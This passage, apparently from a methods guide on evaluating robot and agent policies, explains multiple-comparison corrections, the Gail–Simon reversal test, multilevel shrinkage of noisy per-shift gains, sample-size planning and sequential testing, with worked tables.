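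If we again count only episode noise, 14 of Liu and colleagues' 15 gains are significant without a correction. The exception is the gain under the strong texture. All 14 remain significant after a Holm correction, but only 10 do after a Bonferroni correction. The four that do not are the gains for the faint texture, a new receptacle, two familiar objects and two new receptacles.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies being ranked, and ten policies form 45 pairs. Badithela and colleagues use a generalisation of Holm's procedure that gives each pair a share of the permitted error, then passes that share to the other pairs once the pair is decided. Researchers can also reduce the number of comparisons by naming a few cells of interest before testing. If any other cell gives a surprising result, they can check it by running fresh episodes in that cell, which also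 removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of many noisy gains.

### Testing for a true reversal

A method that helps under one shift and does harm under another matters more to users than one whose benefit merely varies. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for such reversals between groups of patients. Vinnat and Chevret (2022), in *Enrichment Bayesian design for randomized clinical trials using categorical biomarkers*, write out its two sums:

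Q⁺ = Σ (gᵢ/SEᵢ)² over the cells with gains,

Q⁻ = Σ (gᵢ/SEᵢ)² over the cells with losses.

The test uses the smaller sum, so it detects a reversal only if there is strong evidence for both the gains and the losses. The 5% threshold is 2.7 for two cells, 4.2 for three and 9.3 for eight. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, applies the test to differences between proportions, which is the form needed for success rates.

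A good example is Poyarkov and colleagues' comparison of ordinary PPO with PPO started from a supervised model. The standard errors below assume one run of 64 episodes on each of the 15 tests.

| Group | Gain (points) | Standard error | (Gain/SE)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | +13 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Semantics | +7 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Execution | −16 | 5.0 | 10.4 |

Q⁺ is 18.5 and Q⁻ is 10.4. The smaller sum is well above 4.2, so the reversal is unlikely to come from episode noise. But with so few training runs, this is firm evidence about these particular agents and weaker evidence about the two methods.

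Kachaev and colleagues report one loss, of 3 points, when the object moved during the episode. With 128 episodes per agent, Q⁻ is only 0.3, so their data contain no real evidence of a reversal, but they don't rule one out. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that the test based on Q⁻ has little power.

### Pulling noisy cells towards the mean

Corrections for many comparisons control false alarms but leave the noisy scores as they are. A multilevel model adjusts the scores by treating the true gains in different cells as related. If they vary around an average ḡ with standard deviation τ, the adjusted gain in cell i is

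ḡ + [τ²/(τ² + SEᵢ²)] × (gᵢ − ḡ).

The noisier a cell is, the closer its estimate moves to the average. In this invented example, τ is 6 points and the average gain, weighted by 1/(τ² + SEᵢ²), is 10.

| Shift type | Episodes per agent | Measured gain | Standard error | Weight on the cell's own result | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object | 140 | +20 | 6 | 0.5 | +15 |
| New wording | 140 | −4 | 6 | 0.5 | +3 |
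| New starting position | 140 | +10 | 6 | 0.5 | +10 |
| Larger rooms | 35 | +20 | 12 | 0.2 | +12 |

New objects and larger rooms have the same measured gain, but adjustment changes the estimate for larger rooms much more because it is based on a quarter as many episodes. The measured loss with new wording becomes a small gain after adjustment, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so harm is still possible. A paper should report the measured gains beside the adjusted ones so that readers can see losses like this one.

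The adjustment is small when cells clearly differ. In Liu and colleagues' results, τ is about 11 points and the standard errors are 4 to 5, so the starting-pose gain would fall only from 45.8 to about 42. With three or four shift types, τ is very uncertain. The model also assumes that nobody had reason to expect a particular cell to differ. If researchers did expect a difference, such as in a language test for a method that changes only the image encoder, they should include that expectation in the model.

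A fuller model can estimate the effects of the method, level, shift type, training run and seed together. Keller and colleagues use such models to separate sources of variation and estimate how difficult each test item is. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework is for language-model tests in which repeated attempts are grouped by question and questions by subject area. An agent's episodes have a similar structure, with seeds inside cells and cells inside levels. However, if every method has only one trained agent, no model can distinguish a better method from a lucky training run.

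### Planning tests with few trials

The number of episodes needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The next table assumes success rates near 50%, separate episodes for each agent, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the given size. It accounts only for episode noise.

| True difference | Episodes per agent to detect a gain in one cell | Episodes per agent in each of two cells to detect a difference between their gains |
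|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| 20 points | 100 | 200 |
| 30 points | 44 | 87 |

Showing that a method helps more under one shift than another takes twice as many episodes per cell, because the comparison involves four noisy scores instead of two. Running thousands of episodes is practical in a grid world but rarely on a physical robot. Badithela and colleagues report that robotics papers usually summarise a policy from 20 to 30 trials. If two scores each come from 20 trials, the margin of error on their difference is about 31 points.

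*Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. It also recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0% or 100%, where the usual formula fails. If a robot fails all of 20 trials, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

Evaluators can save trials by stopping once the answer is clear, but they need a test designed for early stopping. Running an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test for success-or-failure results that avoids this problem, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended sequential testing to partial credit. Badithela and colleagues extended sequential testing to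 rankings of several policies. Their method runs more trials on policies that are hard to separate, and it needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

However, their ranking uses each policy's mean over one distribution of tasks and environments. To rank policies within each shift type, evaluators would need to apply the same error limit to all of those comparisons together.

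Simulation can supply some of the missing data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate a confidence interval for real performance. To break results down by shift type, evaluators would need real trials under each type, because a simulator may reproduce lighting changes well but slippery objects badly.

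When trials are scarce, testing fewer shift types is often better than testing all of them poorly. A team with 300 trials per policy can test five shift types with a margin of error of 18 points on each difference, or two with a margin of 11. If the team expects new wording and moved objects in deployment, testing only those two shifts is more informative, provided it makes no claim about the shifts it left out.
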